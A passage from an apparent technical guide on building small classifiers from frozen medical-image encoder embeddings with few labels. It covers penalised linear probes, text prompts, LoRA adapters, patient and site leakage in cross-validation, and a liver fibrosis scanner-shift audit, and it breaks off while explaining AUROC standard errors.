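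For nodules, resolution mattered as much as the classifier. Raising the pretraining resolution from 224 to 512 pixels improved AUROC by about 3 to 4% on the CXR-LT 24, CheXpert and Shenzhen sets and by 35.8% on JSRT. Pretraining at high resolution from the start failed, so pretraining began at 224 pixels and then continued at the higher resolution.

Yang and colleagues' comparisons with other encoders are less convincing. Their linear probe on RAD-DINO scored only 0.557 on CXR-LT 24 and 0.746 on CheXpert, while Muthyala and colleagues got 0.758 to 0.876 from RAD-DINO on MIMIC-CXR, depending on the disease. The findings and labels differ, but the large gap suggests that Yang and colleagues tuned the probes for the other encoders poorly.

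The extra flexibility can also hurt when there are few labels. GLoRI raised RAD-DINO's score on CXR-LT 24, which has 207,096 training images, from 0.557 to 0.723. On the Montgomery set, which has 96 training images, it lowered the score of CheXzero, an encoder trained on reports, from 0.970 to 0.653. The hospital with 80 X-rays has a training set close in size to Montgomery's, so it should start with a linear probe and try GLoRI only if the disease appears as small, local findings.

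## Training a small classifier on few labels

The hospital's linear probe has 769 parameters and only 80 training labels, so it will probably classify every training case correctly. That is no evidence that it has learned anything about TB, because it could fit random labels equally well.

### Why 80 cases can always be separated

The probe classifies a training case correctly if its score is positive for TB and negative otherwise. A stricter requirement is a score of exactly +1 for every TB patient and −1 for everyone else. Each patient then gives one equation in the weights, so there are 80 equations and 768 unknowns. This system has a solution for any choice of +1s and −1s as long as no embedding is a weighted sum of the others. For each of the roughly 10²⁴ ways to label 80 cases, there is therefore a probe that classifies all 80 training cases correctly. *Finite-sample performance of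 the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) gives the general result: with fewer cases than dimensions, the data are always linearly separable.

Collecting more labels helps only slowly. Cover showed that, in large samples with coin-flip labels, a linear rule can almost certainly fit every label if the number of dimensions is more than half the number of cases. For 768 dimensions, that means up to about 1,500 cases. Candès and Sur (2018) build on this result in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, and their formula raises the limit to about 3,000 if 90% of the cases share one label. These results are for idealised random data, but they suggest that even a hospital with 1,000 labelled X-rays can't learn anything from training accuracy.

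Separable data also break ordinary logistic regression. With y = +1 for TB and −1 for no TB, training looks for the weights that minimise

loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−y × score))

If some set of weights separates the cases, doubling those weights always pushes every score further in the right direction and lowers the loss. The loss has no minimum, so the software stops at an arbitrary point, usually with predicted probabilities close to 0 and 1.

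### What an L2 penalty changes

An L2 penalty, the usual remedy, adds a cost for large weights:

loss + (λ/2) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₇₆₈²)

λ sets the strength of the penalty, which does not apply to the constant b. With the penalty, the sum has exactly one minimum, and the weights there are finite.

A made-up example with two numbers per patient shows the effect. The first, z₁, rises with shadowing in the lungs, a real but imperfect sign of TB. The second, z₂, is a faint signal unrelated to TB that happens to match the label in all six training patients. The last two columns give the probability of TB predicted by a probe with a very weak penalty and by one with a stronger penalty.

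| Patient | z₁ | z₂ | λ = 0.001 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, TB | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| B, TB | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| C, TB | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| D, no TB | −2.0 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| E, no TB | −1.5 | −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| F, no TB | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| New patient, TB | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

The weakly penalised probe has weights of 0.90 for z₁ and 26.3 for z₂. It gets all six training patients right but misses the new one. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.78 and 0.20, and the probe gets C and F wrong but classifies the new patient correctly. z₂ varies so little that a probe needs a very large weight to rely on it. At λ = 1, the penalty on a weight of 26.3 would be about 346, while a probe with all its weights at zero has a total loss of only 4.2.

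The penalty therefore favours differences that are large across many patients over small ones that happen to fit. It does not distinguish causes from coincidences, so if z₂ strongly reflected which hospital took the image, the penalty would not suppress it.

### The procedure

The hospital first sets its test patients aside. With the rest, it goes through these steps:

1. Run the encoder once over every image and save the embeddings.
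2. Standardise each of the 768 numbers: subtract its mean over the training cases and divide by its standard deviation over the training cases.
3. Split the training patients into five groups. For each candidate λ, train on four groups, score the fifth, and rotate until every group has had its turn. Keep the λ with the best average score.
4. Refit the probe on all the training patients with that λ.

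With nine candidates from 0.0001 to 10,000, step 3 takes 45 fits. This inner cross-validation has to repeat the standardisation inside every fold. *Common pitfalls*, a guide from the makers of the free Python library scikit-learn, recommends a "pipeline", which bundles the preprocessing with the classifier so that the means are computed separately for each fold. If the hospital computes them once from all its images, including the test images, information about the test set leaks into training. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* takes the penalty as C, the inverse of its strength, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. The default is 1.0, and there is no reason to expect it to suit a particular encoder.

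Standardising is a choice to test in step 3, because it changes how strongly the penalty limits the probe's use of each feature. In the example above, it would stretch z₂ from ±0.1 to ±1. The probe with λ = 1 would then rely mostly on z₂ and give the new patient a probability of 0.35.

The choice of λ is unreliable when there are few cases. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, estimated the multiplier for shrinking the weights of a blood pressure model with seven predictors. With 262 patients, the estimate was 0.94, with a 95% range of 0.77 to 1.18. With a random 50 of those patients, it was 0.78, with a range of 0.43 to 1.21. They concluded that penalties are least reliable where overfitting is worst. Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *To tune or not to tune*, warn that tuned L2 logistic regression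 can give highly variable calibration in small datasets. Calibration worsens more than ranking, since shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the order of the patients.

Statisticians have proposed two fixes, one that tends to weaken the penalty and one that tends to strengthen it. *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* points out that each fold trains on fewer cases than the final model will have, so cross-validation tends to pick too strong a penalty. It proposes drawing a larger dataset from the original with replacement, so that each fold's training part is as large as the original. For 80 cases and five folds, that is a dataset of 100. In a probe with 769 parameters, all copies of a patient would have to stay in one fold, or the probe would be scored on cases it had memorised. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression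 methods for risk prediction* describes repeating cross-validation, say 50 times with different folds, and taking a high percentile of the 50 penalties, which favours more shrinkage. These studies concern models with few predictors, so neither fix has been tested much on embeddings. Repeating the cross-validation and taking the median λ is a reasonable compromise and takes a few minutes.

### Other small classifiers

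The nearest-prototype classifier averages the embeddings of the TB cases into one prototype and those of the other cases into another, then assigns a new X-ray to the closer one. With prototypes μ₁ and μ₀, the score is

score = ‖z − μ₀‖² − ‖z − μ₁‖²

The squared terms in z cancel, so this is also a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, with weights proportional to μ₁ − μ₀. A logistic probe's weights approach the same direction as λ grows, so the prototype classifier is in effect a very strongly penalised probe with no hyperparameters to tune.

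A k-nearest-neighbours classifier stores the training embeddings. For a new X-ray, it finds the k most similar embeddings and scores the X-ray by the share of them that come from patients with TB. With k = 5 there are only six possible scores, and if TB cases are rare, non-TB cases will usually outnumber them among the neighbours.

A support vector machine (SVM) in its linear form minimises

½ (w₁² + … + w₇₆₈²) + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y × score)

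A case on the correct side of the boundary with a score beyond 1 adds nothing to the sum, so the weights depend only on cases near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. A kernel SVM replaces the weighted sum of features with a sum of similarities to those cases, such as e^(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²), which allows a curved boundary. Its scores aren't probabilities and need a separate calibration step.

A small neural network, or multi-layer perceptron, computes intermediate numbers, h = max(0, Uz + c), and applies a linear probe to h. With 64 intermediate numbers it has 49,281 parameters, against 769 for the probe. It can represent combinations of features, such as a shadow that matters only in the upper lung, but training it involves more decisions, such as when to stop.

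With 10 labels, none can be spared for tuning, so a nearest-prototype classifier is the natural choice. In *Few-Shot, Now for Real*, Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues (2025) found that adding the labels from a small validation set to the training set, with fixed settings, helped more than using them for validation. With 100 labels, logistic regression or a linear SVM with inner cross-validation is a sensible default. With around 1,000, a kernel SVM or a small network becomes worth trying, with logistic regression as the baseline. These numbers are rules of thumb that assume reasonably balanced classes and depend on how well the encoder already separates cases with and without the disease.

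### Encoder against classifier: the Wisconsin comparison

*From Embeddings to Accuracy* (Li, Merkow and colleagues, 2025) compares how much the choice of classifier and the choice of encoder affect performance. The study used 8,842 radiographs from 7,045 patients, each assigned to one of seven classes: a breathing tube, a feeding tube, a vascular line, air around the lung, air in the abdomen, rib fractures, or a normal study. A medical physicist and a radiologist set the labels by reviewing the reports together. The team trained five kinds of classifier on frozen embeddings from seven encoders, using five-fold cross-validation split by patient. Each round used 64% of the data for training, 16% for tuning and 20% for testing. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the seven classes.

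| Encoder | Best classifier | Best AUROC | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight | SVM, neural network | 0.931 | 0.900 |
| MedSigLIP | neural network | 0.910 | 0.870 |
| RAD-DINO | SVM | 0.907 | 0.861 |
| CXR Foundation | logistic regression | 0.886 | 0.856 |
| BiomedCLIP | SVM | 0.828 | 0.796 |
| DenseNet-121 (photographs) | SVM | 0.811 | 0.761 |
| Med-Flamingo | random forest | 0.785 | 0.701 |

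A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees. Med-Flamingo is a model trained on images and text from medical publications.

The best score varied by almost 15 points across encoders, while the choice of classifier usually changed the score by 3 to 5 points. Most of the difference between classifiers came from k-nearest neighbours, which generally did worst. On MedImageInsight embeddings, the other four classifiers scored between 0.925 and 0.931. A DenseNet-121 fine-tuned end to end scored 0.872, lower than the best classifier on each of four of the frozen encoders.

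Training times differed much more. On an ordinary processor, k-nearest neighbours took 0.004 seconds, logistic regression 2.9, the neural network 6.4, the SVM 39 and the random forest 155. Fine-tuning DenseNet-121 took about seven and a half hours on a graphics processor.

Each classifier in the comparison trained on more than 5,000 images, so the near-tie between logistic regression and a neural network may not hold for the hospital with 80 X-rays. Several members of the team, including Li, had also helped to build MedImageInsight, so a replication by another team on images from elsewhere would test its lead more fairly.

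### Classifying with text prompts

If developers trained the encoder together with a text encoder, the hospital can classify without any labels. It embeds a sentence for each class, such as "chest X-ray showing tuberculosis" and "normal chest X-ray", and measures the cosine similarity between each sentence and the image. With similarities s₁ and s₀, the probability of TB is

e^(s₁/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₀/T))

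Here T is a constant fixed in pretraining. If s₁ = 0.32, s₀ = 0.28 and T = 0.01, the probability is 0.98, so a small difference in similarity can produce a very confident prediction. Using several wordings per class makes the result less dependent on one phrase. For MedSigLIP, the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes averaging the embeddings of several prompts into one per class. RAD-DINO has no text encoder, so it cannot use this method. In models that can, the method's accuracy differs between adults and children.

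The hospital can also combine prompts with labels. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, treat the class name as a few extra labelled images. If a class has n labelled images with mean embedding x̄, and its name has the embedding t, the best estimate of the class's centre is

(n x̄ + κ t) / (n + κ)

A class name counts as much as κ labelled images, where κ is the variance of images within a class divided by the variance of names around the centre of their images. With κ = 4, the name gets half the weight when there are four labelled images and 9% when there are 40. Bensaid and colleagues measured κ at four to eight for encoders trained on images and text together, but they used everyday photographs, not medical images. A disease name may count for less than the name of an everyday object if reports seldom mention the disease.

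Researchers have published dozens of elaborate methods for adapting such encoders to a few labels. Bensaid and colleagues also reran several of them on the same frozen features, and none materially improved on a logistic regression with an L2 penalty that pulls the weights towards the text embeddings instead of towards zero.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested prompts, probes and a combination of the two on nine medical datasets, with an average of four labels per class. The labels were either split equally among the classes or followed the natural frequency of each disease, which could leave some classes with no labels. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 random draws.

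| Method | Tissue | Retina | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | 61.7 | 56.8 | 31.8 |
| Probe, equal classes | 74.7 | 60.5 | 41.9 |
| Probe, natural frequency | 71.0 | 54.4 | 37.7 |
| Combination, equal classes | 81.2 | 63.2 | 44.4 |
| Combination, natural frequency | 75.0 | 61.7 | 44.0 |

Although the probe started from the prompts' text embeddings, it did worse than the prompts alone on retinal photographs with realistic labels. The combination adds each class's text embedding to the sum of its labelled image embeddings, with more weight on the images as labels accumulate, so it can still use the name of a class that has no labels. It beat both the prompts and the probe in every column, so a hospital with a few labels and an encoder that accepts text has little reason to leave the text out.

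### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) adjusts the encoder itself, so it can bring out details that the frozen embedding lacks, and it trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. Inside the encoder, each layer multiplies its input by large matrices. LoRA keeps such a matrix W fixed and adds a correction made of two thin ones:

output = Wx + γBAx

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it has 589,824 weights. With rank 16, A has 16 rows and 768 columns, and B has 768 rows and 16 columns, so the correction has only 24,576 weights to train. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original encoder.

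*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with frozen probes at telling dividing cells from look-alikes, a task that depends on fine detail. The study used seven encoders and two datasets, with about 73,000 and 21,000 marked cells. Training used 0.1%, 1%, 10% or all of the training cells, and the smallest training sets had roughly 50 and 15 cells. Pooled over the encoders, LoRA scored significantly higher than the probe at every size. With all the training cells from the larger dataset, LoRA raised the AUROC of the tissue encoder H-optimus-0 from 0.84 to 0.88 and that of Virchow2 from 0.85 to 0.88. An ordinary ResNet-50 fine-tuned end to end reached 0.87 and beat every frozen probe. LoRA also held up much better than the probes on tumour types absent from training.

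Three things weaken this result. Only the LoRA models trained on randomly altered copies of the images, so part of the gain may come from the extra variety. LoRA was also less dependable. On the smaller dataset, the standard deviation between runs reached 0.128 for one encoder, while no probe's was above 0.003. Finally, the published probe scores for the two datasets agree to two decimals for all nine frozen encoders, including two older ones used as baselines. That is implausible for such different data, so one set may be a copying error.

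Less direct evidence also favours some adjustment of the encoder. In an experiment within the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), the linear probe used the least compute but had the lowest validation AUROC, 0.595. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) cites a benchmark on skin images in which LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning with less than about 80% of the training set. Below 20%, training only the encoder's bias terms, less than a thousandth of its weights, performed best.

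Full fine-tuning on very few patients looks riskier. In *Few-Shot Learning for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI*, Yamagishi, Baba and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a network pretrained on photographs on 20 patients and reached an AUROC of 0.73 on 74 other patients, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.85. When they trained nine networks the same way on 20 patients from a public dataset, the average AUROC was 0.636.

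For the hospital with 80 X-rays, the frozen probe is still the method to try first. It gives nearly the same result each time it is trained, and its score provides a baseline for judging an adapter. An adapter needs a graphics processor and changes the embeddings, so the hospital can't reuse them for its next task. The adapter is worth trying when the finding is small or subtle and more labels no longer improve the probe.

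### Rare positives and wrong labels

If only 8 of the 80 patients have TB, a probe can reach 90% accuracy by predicting that no one has it. Class weighting multiplies each case's loss by the total number of cases divided by twice the size of its class. Each TB case then counts 5 times and each other case 0.56 times, so the two classes carry equal weight. In Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues' tests with an average of 16 labels per class, weighting raised the probe's balanced accuracy by about two points on each kind of image. The weighted probe is trained as though half of all patients had TB, so its TB probabilities are too high and need recalibration. Weighting also adds no information about what TB looks like, and each fold of the inner cross-validation will still contain only one or two TB cases.

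Finding more positive cases helps more than any weighting. Li and colleagues found their cases by searching reports and orders for keywords, and a hospital can do the same before it pays anyone to read images.

Their results also show that a classifier can have a good AUROC and still miss most images of a rare class. The SVM on MedImageInsight embeddings ranked breathing-tube images well, with an AUROC of 0.912, but classified only 19% of them correctly and 54% as feeding tubes. Feeding tubes were five times as common in the data. The labelling may also have contributed, since each X-ray had exactly one label and a patient on a ventilator often has both tubes.

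In training, a probe with a weak penalty will fit a wrong label exactly, while a strong penalty limits the label's influence and a prototype averages it with the other examples. If one of ten "TB" cases is really a healthy person, the TB prototype moves on average a tenth of the way towards the healthy prototype. Wrong labels in the test set make a good classifier look worse than it is. If 10% of the test patients labelled TB don't have it, a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.90 will have a measured AUROC of about 0.86, because it ranks those patients no higher than other healthy people.

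The hospital can look for labeling errors by listing the training cases where the cross-validated prediction disagrees most strongly with the label and asking a second radiologist to reread them. For the test set, a second radiologist should instead reread all the cases or a random sample, because correcting only the labels that disagree with the classifier's predictions would inflate its score.

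### Learning curves and the price of more labels

A learning curve shows how performance grows with the number of labelled patients. To draw one, the hospital keeps a fixed set of test patients and trains on random subsets of the others, say 10, 20, 40 and 80 patients. For each size, it runs the whole procedure, including the choice of λ, on 20 different subsets and plots the average AUROC and its spread.

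In *Sample‐Efficient Transfer Learning for Histopathological Detection of HNSCC*, Nicke, Michelsen and colleagues (2026) trained random forests on frozen embeddings to classify small image patches of head and neck tissue as tumour or normal. The encoder, Tissue Concepts, had not been trained on head and neck cancer. The average AUROC over ten draws was 0.70 (standard deviation 0.15) with one patch per class, 0.83 with four, 0.885 with 64 and 0.893 with 4,096. An encoder pretrained on photographs reached only 0.67 with 4,096 patches per class.

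They also varied the number of patients, training on every patch from 1 to 50 of the 112 and testing on the rest. The AUROC passed 0.90 at 10 patients and then levelled off. Ten patients supply around 3,000 patches, but 128 patches drawn from across the training patients did almost as well. The comparison is rough because the test sets differed, but it fits the team's advice that variety among cases may matter more than volume. The learning curve should therefore show performance by number of patients rather than number of images.

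Suppose the hospital's own learning curve shows AUROCs of 0.74, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.86 at 10, 20, 40 and 80 patients. Each doubling has gained less than the one before, so 80 more labels would probably add about 0.01, which is too little for a small test set to detect. With 20 TB patients and 20 others in the test set, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.06, so small rises and dips in the curve may be due to chance. More labels are worth collecting if the curve is still steep, or if results at the largest size still differ widely between random draws of training patients.

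Unlabelled images can replace some labels. In *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) gave unlabelled images provisional labels based on text prompts, made the class proportions match those of the labelled set, recomputed the class prototypes and repeated this three times. On 12 medical datasets, with 24 unlabelled images per class, balanced accuracy rose by 10.9 points at one label per class, 2.7 at four and 0.3 at 16. With the unlabelled images, one label per class did about as well as four without them. The method works only with an encoder that accepts text, and the benefit is nearly gone once a hospital has a few dozen labels.

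If the curve flattens at too low a level, the hospital would do better to try another encoder, pooling that keeps local detail, or an adapter than to add more labels of the same kind. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu found that classifiers did poorly on datasets whose embeddings didn't cluster by diagnosis, and more labels won't fix that. If the curve flattens at a level the hospital can accept, the next 80 labels are more useful as test cases from another hospital than as training cases from its own.

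## Testing whether the classifier holds at a new site

Suppose the hospital joins with three others, and together they have 400 labelled X-rays, two from each of 200 patients. If they train a classifier on some of these images and test it on the rest, its score will depend heavily on which images they hold back.

| Protocol | Test images | What training and test images share | What can go unnoticed |
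|---|---|---|---|
| Random image split | A random fifth of the X-rays | Patients and hospitals | The classifier recognises individual patients |
| Split by patient | All X-rays of a random fifth of the patients | Hospitals | The classifier relies on differences between hospitals |
| Leave-one-site-out | All X-rays from one hospital, with each hospital taking its turn | The team's earlier design choices | The team chose settings that happen to suit these four hospitals |
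| External validation | X-rays from a fifth hospital, after training has finished | Nothing, if nobody used them earlier | The classifier does badly at hospitals unlike the fifth |

Teams often repeat a random split or a patient split until every case has been in the test set once. This is pooled cross-validation, because every hospital appears in both the training and the test data. (It has nothing to do with pooling the embeddings of patches.)

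With four hospitals, leave-one-site-out validation trains four classifiers, each on data from three hospitals, and tests each on the fourth. The final classifier is a different one, trained on data from all four. The average score therefore estimates how well the training procedure transfers to a new hospital, while external validation tests the final classifier itself. Performance usually drops in external validation. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 70 of 86 radiology algorithms did at least somewhat worse on outside data.

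### Patients in both the training and the test data

With a random image split, each test X-ray has about an 80% chance that the same patient's other X-ray is in the training set. Both X-rays show the same ribs, heart and old scars, so their embeddings are probably close together, and they usually have the same label. A nearest-neighbour classifier can get the test X-ray right by copying the other one's label, even if it has learned nothing about TB. A linear probe can do something similar by fitting features specific to individual patients.

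The problem is worse for tissue, where one slide can supply hundreds of patches. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) measured it on nine prostate biopsy slides from nine patients. Annotators had outlined benign tissue and cancer of Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, which pathologists assign by gland shape. The team embedded the patches with seven frozen tissue encoders and classified each patch by its five nearest neighbours. When the training and test patches came from the same slide, accuracy was 71.5% to 79.6%, depending on the encoder. When the classifier trained on eight slides and was tested on the ninth, accuracy was 47.2% to 59.7%, even though it had far more training patches. Accuracy dropped by 20 to 27 points for every encoder.

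The accuracies on new slides are poor in absolute terms. Based on the benchmark's patch counts, labelling every patch pattern 4 would be right for about 46% of patches, averaged over the slides. Part of the gap may come from the mix of labels on each slide, because always predicting a slide's most common label would be right for about 55%. All nine slides come from one hospital, Radboud in the Netherlands, and each is from a different patient, so the benchmark can't measure leakage between slides from the same patient. Ebbert and Della Corte cite earlier work that found patient overlap inflated performance estimates by up to 41%.

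The remedy is to assign folds by patient instead of by image. The inner cross-validation that chooses the penalty λ needs the same rule. In scikit-learn, GroupKFold takes a list of patient identifiers and keeps all of a patient's images in the same fold.

### Keeping each hospital in one fold

Separating patients still leaves the same hospitals in both the training and test sets. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, tested how much this matters on slides from the TCGA tumour archive. They trained networks end to end, without a frozen encoder, to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours across six cancer types. They compared ordinary three-fold cross-validation with cross-validation that kept all slides from each hospital in the same fold.

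Assigning whole hospitals to folds can leave most of the positive cases in one fold. Howard and colleagues used quadratic programming, an optimisation method, to group hospitals so that the folds were as similar as possible. For 32 of the 58 characteristics, the folds were as well balanced as in ordinary cross-validation. The seven serious imbalances were all in bowel cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed slides.

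Keeping hospitals together lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Ordinary cross-validation had suggested that 56 of the characteristics were predictable, and 20 of those were no longer detectable. These are some of the larger drops:

| Characteristic | Cancer | AUROC, hospitals mixed | AUROC, each hospital in one fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Bowel | 0.883 | 0.795 |
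| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK fusion | Lung (squamous) | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| No progression within 3 years | Lung (squamous) | 0.589 | 0.485 |

Performance dropped much less for characteristics with a visible basis in the tissue. There was no difference for HER2 status in breast cancer or tumour grade in head and neck cancer, and only a slight drop for hormone receptor status in breast cancer.

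The source of the slides explains the ancestry result. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides where most patients had African ancestry, so a network that recognised Chicago's slides could guess ancestry. When hospitals were mixed, the networks also more often misclassified tissue from Chicago's European-ancestry patients as coming from patients with African ancestry, although that comparison included only three such patients.

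Site-preserving folds can also be too pessimistic. If a real link between tissue and outcome exists at only one hospital, the network can't learn it when that hospital is in the test fold. Some of the mutations were rare, so part of their drop in performance may be chance. Howard and colleagues therefore suggest the method as an easy check before external validation. It is also a practical form of leave-one-site-out when there are dozens of small hospitals, since testing on each one separately would leave a handful of patients at a time.

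### The liver fibrosis audit

Leave-one-site-out testing can also reveal simple image-processing mistakes. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, found one in their own work. They used 460 MRI examinations, each labelled with a stage of liver scarring from S1 to S4, which is cirrhosis. Cirrhosis made up 38% of the 157 examinations from scanner A, 61% of the 230 from B1 and 52% of the 73 from B2, so knowing the scanner gives some information about the diagnosis.

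One of their classifiers was a random forest that used 198 hand-designed measurements of the liver's brightness, texture and shape. It did not use embeddings, but the same mistake could happen with them. The forest detected cirrhosis on scanner B2 with an AUROC of 0.726 under pooled cross-validation, but only 0.171 when the team trained it on A and B1 alone.

A score so far below 0.5 means that the forest consistently ranked patients with cirrhosis below the others, which suggests it had learned a rule that works in reverse on the new scanner. The team traced the rule to the step that cropped the liver from each scan. For some image orientations, the crop missed the liver entirely. This happened in 115 of the 460 examinations, and the software then set 189 of the 198 measurements to zero.

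The error affected the scanners differently. On A and B1, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, so the forest could learn that zeros meant cirrhosis. On B2, none of the 22 affected patients had it. The arithmetic fits this explanation well. B2 had 38 patients with cirrhosis and 35 without. A classifier that used only the zeros would rank 22 of the 35 patients without cirrhosis above all 38 with it, and the other 13 would tie with those 38. Its AUROC would be 0.5 × 13/35, or 0.19.

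Pooled cross-validation concealed the problem because some of B2's faulty examinations were in the training data. The forest could then learn the opposite rule for B2, presumably recognising the scanner from the nine measurements that the error had not zeroed. The team corrected the crop and repeated both tests:

| Measurements | Pooled cross-validation | B2 held out |
|---|---|---|
| With the cropping error | 0.726 | 0.171 |
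| After the correction | 0.568 | 0.519 |

The gap between 0.726 and 0.171 is therefore mostly due to the error, and is a poor guide to how much performance classifiers generally lose on new scanners. The corrected forest performs close to chance on B2 under either protocol.

The team then simulated errors of this kind in 24 settings by zeroing or shifting the measurements of 10% to 50% of one scanner's examinations. The forest's overall score under pooled cross-validation never changed by more than 0.013, but its score on the held-out scanner fell by up to 0.090.

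An empty crop would be harder to spot with a frozen encoder, which returns ordinary-looking numbers even for a blank image. The hospital can check for identical or nearly identical embeddings from different patients and count them separately for each site and each diagnosis.

### Counting only pairs from the same site

An AUROC computed over several sites together can be high even if the classifier only recognises the site. Suppose site X has eight patients with cirrhosis and two without, and site Y has two with and eight without. A classifier gives everyone from X a score of 0.8 and everyone from Y a score of 0.2. There are 100 ways to pair a patient with cirrhosis and one without. The classifier ranks 64 of these pairs correctly, ties on 32 and gets four wrong, for an AUROC of 0.80. Within each site, every patient has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

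Pritha and colleagues avoided this by choosing a within-site concordance index as their main measure before computing it for any model:

C = Σₛ Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ ( 1[rᵢ > rⱼ] + ½ · 1[rᵢ = rⱼ] ) / Σₛ Nₛ

The index s runs over the sites, and the inner sum runs over every pair of patients from site s in which patient i has a later stage than patient j. Nₛ is the number of such pairs at site s. The risk score r is the predicted probability of stage S2 or later plus the predicted probability of S4, so it lies between 0 and 2. 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a correctly ordered pair counts as 1 and a tie counts as ½. As with AUROC, C is 1 when every pair is ordered correctly, and it is 0.5 in the two-scanner example, where all 32 within-scanner pairs are ties.

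The measure's advantages over separate AUROCs are that it uses all four stages and doesn't depend on a very small group, such as the five patients on B2 with stage S1. A large site supplies more pairs and so influences C more, which is a reason to report each site's own value as well.

The team used C to compare the corrected forest with a deep network it trained on the scans. "Familiar scanners" means all three scanners were in the training data, and "new scanner" means the test site was left out of training (leave-one-site-out).

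| Classifier | Familiar scanners | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.750 | 0.646 |
| Random forest | 0.723 | 0.561 |
| Average of the two | 0.754 | 0.625 |

The difference between the network and the forest could have been due to chance on familiar scanners, but the forest was significantly worse on a new scanner. A team that used only pooled cross-validation would have had no reason to prefer the network, and might have picked the average of the two models. A linear probe on frozen DINOv2 embeddings scored 0.599 on new scanners, below the network overall but above it on scanner A.

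Pritha and colleagues also tried harmonisation, which adjusts the measurements so that different sites look statistically alike. ComBat, a common method, shifts and rescales each measurement separately for every scanner. It raised the forest's C on new scanners from 0.561 to 0.584, while plain standardisation within each scanner gave 0.559. After either adjustment, another random forest could still identify the scanner almost perfectly. Logistic regression with ComBat reached 0.643, about the same as the deep network, but the team chose that combination after seeing the results and so does not count it as a finding. Both adjustments require a batch of unlabelled examinations from the new scanner before the classifier can score a patient there.

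Adding 40 labelled examinations from the new scanner, scanner A, to the training data helped more. The forest's AUROC for stage S2 or later on that scanner rose from 0.566 to 0.773.

The audit covers only one dataset and three scanners, and the team had developed both classifiers on the same 460 examinations, using B2 as the check. The network that located the liver had also trained on images from all three scanners, though not on their fibrosis labels. Therefore, no scanner was truly unseen, and the team has not tested its conclusions on outside patients.

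### The same comparison on tissue patches

Pritha and colleagues repeated the comparison with frozen encoders, which is closer to the hospital's situation. They used 25,853 patches of lymph node tissue from 51 patients at four hospitals, and 11% of the patches contained tumour. The encoders were the general-purpose DINOv2 and two tissue encoders, Phikon and Phikon-v2. The classifier was a logistic regression with fixed settings, and the table gives its AUROC for tumour:

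| Test | DINOv2 | Phikon | Phikon-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch split | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Split by patient | 0.849 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| Leave-one-hospital-out | 0.877 | 0.977 | 0.957 |
| Leave-one-hospital-out, with ComBat | 0.876 | 0.933 | 0.921 |

A random split made all three encoders look nearly perfect. Splitting by patient lowered DINOv2's score by 0.149 and Phikon's by only 0.010, even though Phikon's embeddings contain more information about the patient. For 91% of patches, the most similar Phikon embedding came from the same slide, compared with 50% for DINOv2.

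Phikon did well on new patients because its embeddings represent tumour similarly across patients. The test took the difference between the average tumour and average normal embeddings on one slide, then ranked another patient's patches along that direction. The AUROC was 0.842 for Phikon and 0.608 for DINOv2. An encoder's embeddings can therefore contain a strong patient-specific signal and still transfer well, so a hospital can't judge transfer by measuring that signal alone.

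ComBat lowered the scores of both tissue encoders at new hospitals. This is likely because the share of patches containing tumour differed between hospitals (from 0.5% to 15%), so equalizing the hospitals' averages also removed some of the real difference between tumour and normal tissue.

The averages over hospitals are less precise than their three decimal places imply, because one of the four hospitals had only 31 tumour patches and another had only two patients. Cropping the patches instead of shrinking them lowered DINOv2's AUROC at the two-patient hospital from 0.838 to 0.688.

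### How uncertain a small test is

Suppose the hospitals test their finished classifier at a fifth hospital, on 20 patients with TB and 80 without, one X-ray each, and get an AUROC of 0.85. A formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates the standard error (SE) of an AUROC, A, from the number of positives, P, and negatives, N:

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (P × N)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

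Q₁ approximates the chance that two random TB patients both score higher than one random patient without TB. Q₂ approximates the chance that one random TB patient scores higher than two random patients without it. The calculation has four steps:

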